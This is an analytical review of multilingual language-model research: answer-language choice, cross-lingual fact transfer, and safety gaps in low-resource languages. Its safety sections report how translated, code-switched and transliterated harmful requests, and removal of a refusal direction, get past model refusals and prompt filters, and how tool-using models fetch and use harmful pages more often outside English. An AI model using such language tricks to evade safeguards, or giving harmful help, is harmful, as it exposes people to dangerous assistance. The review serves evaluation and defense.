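A mixed prompt often leaves the model to work out which language the user wants. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 real Korean–English conversations with chatbots and found that only 45 specified the language of the answer. They then built a test from prompts where human annotators agreed on the expected language.

Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered in the expected language 61 to 86 percent of the time when a sentence in one language contained text in another. They did so 58 to 68 percent of the time when the instruction was in one language and the text to work on was in another. All five were almost perfect when told which language to answer in, which suggests that they could write in the expected language but often failed to infer which one it was.

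Models mostly erred by answering in Korean when the user expected English, rather than the reverse. The same bias appeared in other language pairs. When English questions contained Chinese phrases, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8 percent of the time. The language of the answer tended to depend on the language of the last word and how much of the prompt was in each script.

A correct answer may be useless to the reader if it's in the wrong language. The annotators in this test, though, could read both languages at a basic level or better, so many of the mismatches would have been an annoyance to them rather than a complete failure. The problem also occurs without mixed prompts. *SASFT* (2025) found models switching into Chinese when the answer should have been entirely in another language, most often Thai or Arabic.

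### Mixed and transliterated harmful requests

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites an early study in which mixed harmful prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67 percent of the time and GPT-4's 40 percent of the time. Both models are now old.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) compared how three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters responded to four versions of the same prompts. The versions were fully translated, code-switched, transliterated, and translated back and forth to produce the awkward wording known as translationese. The study used 385 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, in 18 languages across four resource tiers.

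The study's "attack success rate" is the share of responses that a judge model did not label as refusals, so it can include harmless responses. A filter removed responses in an unexpected language or with garbled characters, but it could not remove fluent answers that were irrelevant or useless. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on the translated Yoruba prompts was 100 percent. Gaikwad counted only unsafe responses and found a rate of at most about 10 percent for the same model in Yoruba. The prompts differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how the responses were labeled.

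Llama failed to refuse about 8 percent of fully translated prompts in the best-resourced tier of languages and over 70 percent in the bottom two tiers. The pattern was flatter for code-switched prompts. In Yoruba and Zulu, Llama failed to refuse 82 and 85 percent of code-switched prompts, compared with 100 and 97 percent of full translations. Aya failed to refuse 62 percent of code-switched prompts in each language, compared with an average of about 35 percent of full translations in their tier. A mix can therefore draw fewer refusals than a full translation, at least by this measure.

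Translationese raised Llama's non-refusal rate in Hindi from 15 to 48 percent. The extra rounds of translation may have weakened the safeguards, but they may also have made some of the requests less harmful.

The transliteration results need the most caution. Ifebi and colleagues report rates of 84 to 99 percent for some models in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Korean, and conclude that the risk depends on script. But Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanising it should change little apart from accents. Qwen's reported rate still falls from 75 percent for translated Yoruba to zero for transliterated Yoruba. The paper also reports that Qwen's rate is 38 points lower for transliterated Yoruba than for English, and 48 points lower for Russian than for English. The first gap implies an English rate of 38 percent, which makes a 48-point fall impossible, so an error in the processing or reporting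 seems likely.

### Translating only part of a harmful request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split each of 190 requests into the part that asks for something and the part that describes the harmful content. They put each part in English, Spanish or Chinese, which gave nine versions of each request, and kept the connecting words in English. The table shows harmful-response rates for English and Spanish.

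| Model | Both parts English | Only the request in Spanish | Only the content in Spanish | Both parts Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |

Most of the mixed prompts fall within the range. When only the content is in Spanish, DeepSeek and Mistral each go about one point above the upper end, a difference of two responses. For the three models other than GPT-5.4-mini, all the English–Chinese mixes fall within the range. Using Spanish for one part and Chinese for the other did not produce clearly more unsafe output than using either language for both parts.

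Even so, the average of two languages' rates can be a poor estimate of the rate for a mix. For Gemini, the English and Spanish rates average 6.7 percent, but the rates for the two mixes were 3.7 and 9.6 percent. Which part of the prompt was in Spanish made more difference than mixing the languages did.

This may be partly an effect of length. In the Chinese prompts, the translated content was more than twice as long as the translated request, so translating the content put more Chinese in the prompt. All four models refused more often when only the request was in Spanish than when only the content was, by 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points, but only Mistral's 13.7-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

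The labels are better than in most such studies, though imperfect. Human reviewers found 15 of 185 responses unsafe. The main judge model marked 20 as unsafe, including 14 of those 15, so the rates in the table may be somewhat too high. It matched the human refusal labels on 182 responses.

Zhou and colleagues started with 300 requests and removed 110 that failed checks on how well they could be divided and translated. Of the remaining 190, none concerned copyright and only three concerned chemical or biological harm. Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource languages, so the results may not apply to a mix of English and Yoruba.

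Mixing languages can also affect the separate filters that many products use to screen prompts. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested filters on mixed-language prompts that participants had written for image generators. One filter, ShieldGemma, classed 2.13 percent of the prompts as safe in their mixed form but unsafe once the non-English text was translated into English. The filter flagged fewer than 10 percent of the prompts in either form, so it missed more than a fifth of those it would have flagged in English.

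## Why do the rates differ?

Factual errors and unsafe outputs have different causes, so a language can differ greatly from others in one rate and only slightly in the other. A model needs specific knowledge to answer a factual question, and that knowledge may exist mainly in texts in another language. Refusing a harmful request takes no rare knowledge, but the model has to detect that the request is harmful, and that detection has to trigger a refusal.

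### Three ways to get a fact wrong

A model may answer a question wrongly in Korean because it never learned the fact in any language. It may also have learned the fact from German text but be unable to retrieve it in Korean. Or it may retrieve the fact but express it badly, for example by garbling a name. The wrong answers can look the same in all three cases.

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes by using facts documented in only one language. They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as a German article about the actor who dubs Brad Pitt. They wrote 384 questions from these articles, translated each into the other 11 languages and had people check the results.

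Their overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the source language and in another language. Their transfer score covers only the questions it gets right in the source language, and gives the share it also gets right elsewhere. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score therefore gives the model's accuracy in the source language, and the questions can be sorted into three groups:

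| Model | Wrong in source language | Right in source language only | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 19% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 9% | 3% |

The small open models failed mostly because they could not recall the fact even in its own language. The commercial models, all from 2024 or early 2025, recalled far more facts but failed on over a third of those when asked in another language. Increasing model size improved recall more than transfer between languages. In the Qwen 2.5 family, a fivefold increase in size beyond 14 billion parameters raised the transfer score by only about 7 points.

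Most of the loss seems to happen at retrieval. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the Wikipedia text along with the question, its transfer score rose from 62 to 96 percent, so the model could evidently understand the questions and express the answers in the other languages. Naming the source language as a hint raised the score to 70 percent, and giving the article's title raised it to 76 percent.

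*Paths Not Taken* (2025) looks for the same distinction inside a model by checking which word each layer would produce if it were the last. When a model answered correctly in another language, the English answer tended to appear in the middle layers and the translated answer only near the end. In some failures, the English answer appeared but the model did not translate it. In most failures, the correct English answer never appeared, so recall had failed before translation.

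A model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to access the knowledge, though. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) distinguishes systematic errors, which we would expect if the model could access the knowledge in only one language, from random errors around the right answer. If the errors are random, asking the model several times and combining its answers should help.

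### Why knowledge stays in one language

Models transfer knowledge more easily between languages that share a script. In Goldman and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was high between German, Spanish and Indonesian, which all use Latin letters, but only 23.5 percent from Portuguese to Japanese.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found the same pattern in five newer open models that reason before answering. They used the *ECLeKTic* questions and a second set covering 31 languages, and adjusted for the model, the source language and how well the model reads the language of the question. A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. Once they accounted for script, a shared language family made no significant difference.

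The barrier remained even though the models almost always reasoned in English. Part of the problem was matching names across scripts. When Bandarkar and colleagues started Qwen3-235B's reasoning with the key name in its original language, its accuracy rose from 26.1 to 28.6 percent on cross-script questions and stayed at 32.7 percent on same-script questions. This closed more than a third of the gap for that model, but less for the other two they tested. They also found that answers varied more between runs in low-resource languages, which suggests that some of the errors are random.

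The barrier forms early in training. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained bilingual models from scratch and inserted 2,048 invented facts into the text, such as the products of a made-up company. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, then fitted this equation:

accuracy in language A = α + β<sub>A</sub> × (mentions in A) + β<sub>B</sub> × (mentions in B)

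The ratio β<sub>B</sub>/β<sub>A</sub> is the value of a mention in language B relative to a mention in language A. For English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9 percent in a model with 360 million parameters, so it would take more than 100 mentions in B to equal the value of one in A. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was still only 5.9 percent.

To isolate the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. The copies had the same grammar and were split into tokens at the same points, but each had its own set of tokens, as if they were different languages. Facts learned in one copy did not transfer to the other at all. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent a model from sharing facts between languages, even when words in both are split into the same number of pieces.

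Differences in tokens are unlikely to be the only cause. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, so that both languages used the same tokens, raised the value of a foreign mention to only 12.6 percent. Word-by-word translation is crude, which may explain some of the shortfall, but differences between the languages themselves probably matter too.

These values are far below the 60 to 67 percent transfer scores of the commercial models in *ECLeKTic*, but the two measures are not equivalent. Commercial models are larger and go through further training. They may also have seen some of the facts in several languages, since a subject with no Wikipedia article in a language may still be covered elsewhere in that language. Newer benchmarks still find a barrier between languages. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) reports that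 when models work in six other languages, including French and Polish, they cannot retrieve much of what they learned from English.

### Facts that were never there to transfer

Removing facts from the training text is a more direct way to distinguish missing knowledge from failed transfer. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a small English model on Persian text. For one version of the model, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the people, places and things they would ask about. They then tested each model on multiple-choice questions with five options.

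On facts the models answered correctly in English, Persian accuracy was 60 percent after training on the full Persian text and 40 percent when the sentences about the subject were deleted from that text. The original English model, which had not been trained on Persian, scored 28 percent. So transfer from English added about 12 points, and training on Persian sentences about the subject added another 20.

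The model trained without those sentences did much worse on Persian subjects, such as historical figures from Iran, than on globally known ones. The cause was missing knowledge, since even in English the model got only 21 percent of the Persian-related questions right, about what guessing would give, compared with 61 percent of the general ones. The typical Persian subject appeared only 284 times in the English training text, compared with 196,000 times for the typical general subject, so better transfer from English could do little to improve answers about Persian subjects.

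### Local facts can reverse the gap

Models can be more accurate in the local language when a fact appears mainly in local sources. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and translated them into English. All four commercial models they tested were more accurate in the original language than in English, but Gemma 4 31B was the only open model that was. It also did better in Hindi than in English on *IndicQuest*'s questions about India.

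Local knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because some commercial models also did better in the original language on questions with no local content, such as mathematics. Subtracting the advantage on those questions from the advantage on local questions gives an estimate of how much more the original language helps with local facts. The table shows accuracy in the original language minus accuracy in English, in percentage points.

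| Model | Locally documented facts | Questions with no local content | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +11.9 | +5.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +9.1 | +2.7 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.2 | +1.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +6.0 | −1.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −3.2 | −9.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.9 | −16.3 | 10.4 |

The last column is positive for every model in the table, including those that do worse in the local language overall. Weaker models seem to have the same kind of advantage on local facts, but their poor command of the language outweighs it.

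Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, reached the same conclusion for 13 languages and about 80 models. After a similar subtraction, adjusted for question difficulty, the local language had an advantage on local facts in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language they report. Their estimate is probably somewhat too high, because they translated the local questions into English but took the general ones from a test translated out of English. Any loss of quality in translation would therefore inflate the apparent advantage.

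*MultiLoKo* (2025) also reports better results in the original language for most of its 31 languages, with Hindi as the exception. A product could therefore have a higher factual error rate in English than in Greek if its English-speaking users asked mainly about Greece.

Local facts are harder for models even in the original language. In Romanou and colleagues' test, the commercial models were 14.5 points less accurate on locally documented facts than on widely documented facts about the same regions. The models got some questions wrong in both languages, which suggests they lacked the knowledge.

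Web search can supply missing facts, but it adds another way for answers to depend on the language of the question. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. When only one article contained the answer, commercial models generally found it whichever language the question was in. When the articles disagreed, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question, so users asking the same question in different languages could get different answers.

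### The direction behind a refusal

Unsafe output raises a different question: does the model fail to register that a request is harmful, or does it register this and answer anyway? Researchers have looked for the answer in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. They average the activations over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

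direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Researchers can compute a single harmfulness score for a prompt by multiplying its activations by this direction, number by number, and adding up the results. They can also add the direction to the activations or subtract it while the model is running, and see whether refusals change.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They calculated a direction in the models' internal activations from English prompts. Removing it made the models comply with most harmful requests in the other languages too, so refusals seem to depend on a mechanism shared across languages. They attributed the weaker refusals outside English to harmful and harmless prompts being less clearly separated in the activations.

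Their own figures suggest that overlap alone does not explain the failures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two groups were more distinct in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22, where higher means more distinct). But the model failed to refuse 83 percent of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 4 percent in German.

### Registered as harmful, but not refused

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the information about harm is usually present in the model but does not lead to a refusal. They tested three open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. The low-resource group was Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

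| Harmful prompts refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The judge model counted garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language replies as non-refusals. Many of the other low-resource responses may therefore have been unusable, as many were in Dahir's Somali test of the same three models.

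Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. This was often true even in languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

An invented example shows how a model could rank prompts well by harmfulness and still fail to refuse harmful ones. Suppose the model gives each prompt a harmfulness score and refuses those above 4. In French, harmless prompts score around 1 and harmful ones around 7, so it refuses the right ones. In Khmer, harmless prompts score around −2 and harmful ones around 3. A threshold of 0.5 would still separate the two groups, but most of the harmful prompts fall below 4, so the model doesn't refuse them.

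In the proposed fix, a small classifier, with a threshold set for the language, first classifies a prompt as harmful or harmless. If the prompt is harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which pushes them into the range where refusals normally occur. If it is harmless, the system removes that direction. The model's weights do not change.

Setting the classifier's threshold with only one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones in the target language often made the classifier clearly more accurate. The full repair used 32 of each. In the low-resource languages, it raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9 to 67.2 percent on average, and refusals of harmless prompts only from 9.9 to 12.7 percent. The next table shows the difference between those two refusal rates in percentage points. A higher number means the model refuses more selectively.

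| Model | No repair | No target-language examples | 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |

Without examples in the target language, the repair made Llama worse. A threshold that works in high-resource languages can therefore be wrong for others.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. For Gemma, 94 percent were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. For Qwen, 68 percent were prompts that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model still did not refuse after the direction was added. In Amharic, this happened with 52 percent of all harmful prompts sent to Qwen. Garbled replies count as non-refusals, so one possible reason is that Qwen cannot write a clear refusal in Amharic.

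Being able to separate prompts by score also doesn't prove that the model represents harm itself. The harmful prompts came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions, so the direction may partly reflect subject or style. The experiments that add and remove the direction are stronger evidence because they show that it affects refusals.

### Is the representation of harm shared?

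*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this account. It examines models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and concludes that these models have no language-independent representation of harm.

They calculated a direction from English prompts alone. In each African language, they then took the average difference between harmful and safe prompts and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

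retained share = (English difference · other language's difference) / (English difference · English difference)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A share of 100 percent would mean that harmful and safe prompts in another language were as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. In the main results for three models, the share was below 10 percent in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent.

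A signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts can be much weaker in another language than in English and still rank the prompts well. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts score 10 units apart on average in English but 0.8 apart in Twi, so that Twi retains 8 percent of the difference. If scores within each Twi group typically vary by 0.3 units, a harmful prompt still outscores a harmless one about 97 percent of the time. Oppong and colleagues measured the size of the signal, while Aziz and colleagues measured mainly how well it ranks prompts.

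In Qwen2.5, the retained share was about −1 percent in both Amharic and Swahili, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than safe ones. These negative values are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found that scores from a Qwen2.5 model of similar size ranked prompts well above chance in the same two languages.

Differences in method may explain why the two studies' results differ. Oppong and colleagues compared all the models at layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most (10 in Llama and 15 in Qwen). Aziz and colleagues also computed a direction from ten languages combined, and removing it reduced refusals in Qwen more than removing the English direction did. The two studies also used different prompts. The results from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety* are therefore good evidence that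 an English direction fits these languages poorly, but weak evidence that the models lack any shared representation of harm.

Oppong and colleagues did not add or remove the direction, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Their explanation is closer to that of Aziz and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. They think the models may encode the harmful meaning without passing it on to the refusal mechanism. They cite a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request.

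Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, intervened by adding the English refusal direction and found that languages share it to varying degrees. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B complied with harmful requests before and after the intervention.

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

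The English direction has a strong effect even in Bashkir and Tajik, so these languages share at least part of the English refusal mechanism. But it does not bring refusals close to the English level. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts work poorly, even in the languages they came from. The most plausible reading of the three studies is that models share a signal of harm across languages, but the signal is weaker and less reliable in languages they handle badly.

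### Word splitting and safety training

Splitting words into more tokens is a common explanation for poor results in low-resource languages, but there is little direct evidence that it makes models less safe. Oppong and colleagues suspect it distorted their Amharic results, because the models often produced corrupted Amharic text, but they did not test this.

A shared script helps facts transfer between languages, but whether a language shares a script with English predicts refusal rates poorly. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 81 percent of harmful prompts in Japanese but only 23 percent in Swahili, even though Swahili uses the same alphabet as English.

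A lack of safety training in a language is a more plausible cause, but also hard to test, because developers rarely publish how much of their safety data is in each language. Wang and colleagues use "safety-aligned" in their paper's title to mean languages in which a model reliably refuses, whatever its training data, so the term doesn't indicate whether the model had safety training in those languages. Oppong and colleagues note that models of the size they tested have no explicit safety training in African languages, but they could find no suitable comparison language to show whether such training would have helped.

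The evidence from Apertus-8B is indirect. Whatever its developers changed in the newer version helped in English and German but not in Hausa, Zulu or Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues closed about half of the gap in refusals between low- and high-resource languages using 64 examples per language and no retraining, which suggests that more safety training isn't the only remedy.

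## How much of a measured difference comes from the test itself?

A measured gap between languages can also come from the test. If a translator changes a number in a maths problem, a model can solve the translated problem correctly and still be marked wrong. If a judge model is poor at Amharic, it may miss unsafe answers in Amharic. Faults like these can hide a real difference in the model's behaviour or create the appearance of one.

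### Translation errors in accuracy tests

MGSM is a set of 250 school maths problems, professionally translated from English into ten other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on it. GPT-5 got 97.6 percent right in English and 95.2 percent in Swahili but only 80.0 percent in French, which is surprisingly low for a high-resource language. The test itself caused nearly all of the French shortfall.

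The scoring script expected English number formats, so it misread French answers such as "2.000" for two thousand. Fixing this raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting mistranslated questions added another 8.4. In the German version, for instance, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", and a question about how many girls were not in the scouts had lost its "not". The table shows how far each model's score was below its English score, before and after both corrections.

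| Model and language | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 15.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 points | 12.0 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 points | 18.4 points |

Gemma's very large Bengali gap arose mainly because it wrote its answers in Bengali digits, which the scoring script could not read. The two Swahili gaps hardly changed, so they probably reflect the models.

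The corrected test may understate the gaps, though. Peter and colleagues looked for translation errors in questions that most strong models had failed, had Gemini retranslate those questions, and repeated the process if models still failed. This could also remove some questions that were sound but hard for models in a particular language.

Machine translation causes similar errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines five English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. In French, a question about whether an act was morally wrong used the word "faux", which means factually false. In Slovenian, feet became metres in a calculation. In Danish, a question about stopping distance became one about stopping time.

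Models scored about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with a translation error, after adjustment for faults in the English original and for whether the model had answered the English version correctly. By that estimate, errors in a quarter of the questions would lower a language's average score by at most 2 points. The true effect may be larger, because language models flagged the errors and often disagreed with professional translators about them. Removing the estimated effect changed the models' scores much more than their ranking, so translation errors are a bigger concern for comparing languages than for choosing between models.

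Some translation errors are easy to find by comparing numbers, though this check doesn't detect others, such as a dropped "not". *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared the numbers in nine translations of each question and found four substantive mismatches. One of them caused the study's only two scores of 0 percent, in Bengali and Chinese.

Translation can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that translating a question separately from its answer options can give the answer away through grammatical gender. Suppose the question is which object broke, the vase or the table. If the Spanish version uses the feminine adjective "rota" (broken), a model could pick "la mesa" (the table) over "el jarrón" (the vase) from grammar alone.

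The same paper documents translation errors in Global-MMLU, the test Anthropic uses for its published scores by language. The gaps between languages in Claude Fable 5.2's scores on that test are so small that a few faulty questions could account for much of them.

Collecting questions in the original language avoids some of these problems but brings others. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) audited MILU, a test built from questions found online in Indian languages. Some questions referred to missing figures or passages, and others were incomplete or mixed two languages. Cleaning the test changed accuracy most in the languages whose questions had the most faults, so part of the original difference between languages came from those faults.

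### Translated and adapted harmful requests

In a safety test, a bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one. This lowers the harmful-response rate even if the model's safeguards are no better in that language. Marx and Dunaiski found that attacks in isiXhosa and isiZulu succeeded less often than in the other languages they tested. Success correlated strongly with translation quality, and they concluded that poor translation was a more likely cause than better safeguards.

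Translation quality does not seem to explain most of the variation in larger samples. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) scored each prompt on how much less safe it was in another language than in English. The correlation between this score and translation quality was only about −0.10. But the average score was 0.58 for the worst translations and 0.13 for the best, so a few very bad translations can distort a small test.

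Accurately translated requests can also differ from what local users would ask. A Ugandan user is more likely to ask about cheating in Uganda's national exams than in the generic online exams mentioned in an American benchmark. *TukaBench* had translators put 100 harmful English requests into seven African languages, once with the original Western setting and once with an African setting. It also tested both versions in English. The table shows harmful-response rates.

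| Model | English, original | English, adapted | Yoruba, original | Yoruba, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 23% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 20% | 16% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 17% | 58% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 11% | 7% | 9% |

*TukaBench* concludes that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk. For these five models, however, adapting the requests raised the English rate at least as much as the Yoruba rate. The adapted requests contain more names and details and are not strictly equivalent to the originals, so their content may matter more than how well they fit the language.

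The choice of requests also changes the language gap. GPT-4o's rate is 17 points higher in Yoruba than in English on both the original and the adapted requests, but the Yoruba rate is nearly seven times the English rate on one set and less than twice on the other. Grok 4.3's rate is higher in Yoruba on the original requests but higher in English on the adapted ones. Each set has 100 requests, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

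Neuwinger and colleagues also wrote culturally localised prompts and found that these exposed failures that translated prompts missed. They treat the localised prompts as a way to cover more kinds of failure, and do not claim they are stronger attacks.

### Unusable responses counted as safe

A judge model that has to choose between "harmful" and "harmless" must put gibberish somewhere. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) told its judges to consider an answer safe if it was incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical. Other studies count every response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Dahir's Somali results for Llama-3.1-8B (7 refusals, 12 harmful answers and 81 unusable responses) show how much the rule matters:

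| Treatment of unusable responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Leave them out | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Count every non-refusal as a failure | 93 of 100 (93%) |

The same model refused all 100 requests in English, so its rate there is zero under every rule. The first rule measures how often a harmful request gets harmful help. The second comes closer to measuring the safeguards, because it covers only the cases where the model produced a usable response. The third combines unsafe output and poor Somali in one rate.

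*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found similar failures in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B understood 82 percent of English prompts but only 8 percent of Yoruba ones, and sometimes just repeated the prompt. Models that understood more of the prompts gave fewer harmful answers in Nigerian Pidgin (a correlation of −0.76) but slightly more in Yoruba (0.25). Low harm rates in Yoruba therefore mostly came from models that had failed to engage with the request.

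### Harm falls without more refusals

The most detailed evidence comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which tested ten models that can fetch web pages. The researchers gave the models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that directly helped with the task. They translated the requests into six languages but kept the pages in English. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help.

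The first safeguard was weaker outside English in every model. On average, models fetched the page for 46.9 percent of the English requests and 67.4 percent of the translated ones. In four commercial models, the increase from English to Igbo was limited to harmful requests, for which the rate rose from 39.1 to 73.3 percent. The rate for harmless requests stayed near 95 percent in both languages.

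The pattern held when those four models had to find an address themselves. They tried to fetch a page for 14.9 percent of the English requests and 23.9 to 57.9 percent of the translated ones, depending on the language.

The small models, four open ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters, behaved differently from the commercial models after fetching the page. The lower-resource languages in this table are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

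| | Small models, English | Small models, lower-resource | Commercial models, English | Commercial models, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the page | 61.7% | 92.1% | 39.1% | 70.9% |
| Gave harmful help after fetching | 64.3% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Harmful help, as a share of all scored requests | 32% | 47% | 18% | 43% |

In the second row, the small models look safer in the lower-resource languages, where harm fell by 11.6 points, mostly because their answers were worse. Refusals stayed near 25 percent of responses, while the share of responses that failed to do the task, because they were generic, confused or incoherent, rose from 8.2 to 22.0 percent.

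A separate test supports this explanation. Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise each request's goal in English, without using any tools. The small models identified the goal of 99.2 percent of English requests, but between 10.0 and 48.4 percent of requests in the four lower-resource languages. Harm was about the same as in English on requests they understood (71.0 against 67.9 percent), but fell from 63.8 to 53.7 percent on those they didn't. Those figures exclude copyright requests.

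More than half of the misunderstood requests still led to harmful answers, probably because the fetched page was in English and already contained the harmful information.

The last row of the table shows a second way to misread the result. Although the small models gave harmful help less often after fetching a page, they fetched so many more pages that a larger share of all requests ended in harmful help. (The row leaves out answers that the researchers could not score, so it is not the product of the first two.)

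In another experiment, the request stayed in English, but the page was in another language and the model had to answer in that language. Among the small models' non-harmful answers in Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9 percent were real refusals, while 79.2 percent either were unusable or declined the request because of difficulty with the language. The second figure falls to 62.5 percent if generic answers, which may be deliberate evasions, don't count as failures.

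The commercial models gave harmful answers 57.4 percent of the time when they had to answer in the page's language and 50.3 percent of the time when they had to answer in English. The increase came mainly from Chinese and Hindi. Translating the page without requiring an answer in its language produced no consistent increase.

Bad translation does not explain the main results. When the researchers kept only the 202 Igbo requests that three judge models accepted as faithful translations, the average rise in fetching fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points, and the changes in harm were much the same. But in Hindi, using a different translation model reduced the commercial models' small rise in fetching from 4.3 points to 1.0.

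The labels are less certain because GPT-4o decided which answers were harmful, and native speakers checked its decisions only in English, Chinese and Hindi. A judge model also separated refusals from failures, with no human check. The harm labels for the small models may be more reliable than this suggests, since about 71 percent of their answers to Igbo and Swahili requests were in English, one of the checked languages.

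### How a better model can look less safe

If a model's poor command of a language keeps its harmful-response rate low, a more capable successor can have a higher rate even if its safeguards improve. Suppose an old model gives usable responses to 40 of 100 harmful requests in some language, helping with 8 and refusing 32. Its successor gives usable responses to 95, helping with 12 and refusing 83. The share of usable responses that are harmful falls from 20 to 13 percent, but the harmful-response rate across all 100 requests rises from 8 to 12 percent.

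*TukaBench* reports a difference between languages that may be real. On 343 harmful requests in Amharic, the harmful-response rate rose from 13.1 percent for Grok 3 to 18.4 percent for Grok 4.3, while in English it fell from 38.5 to 23.6 percent.

| Amharic responses | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Off-target | 50.2% | 27.4% |
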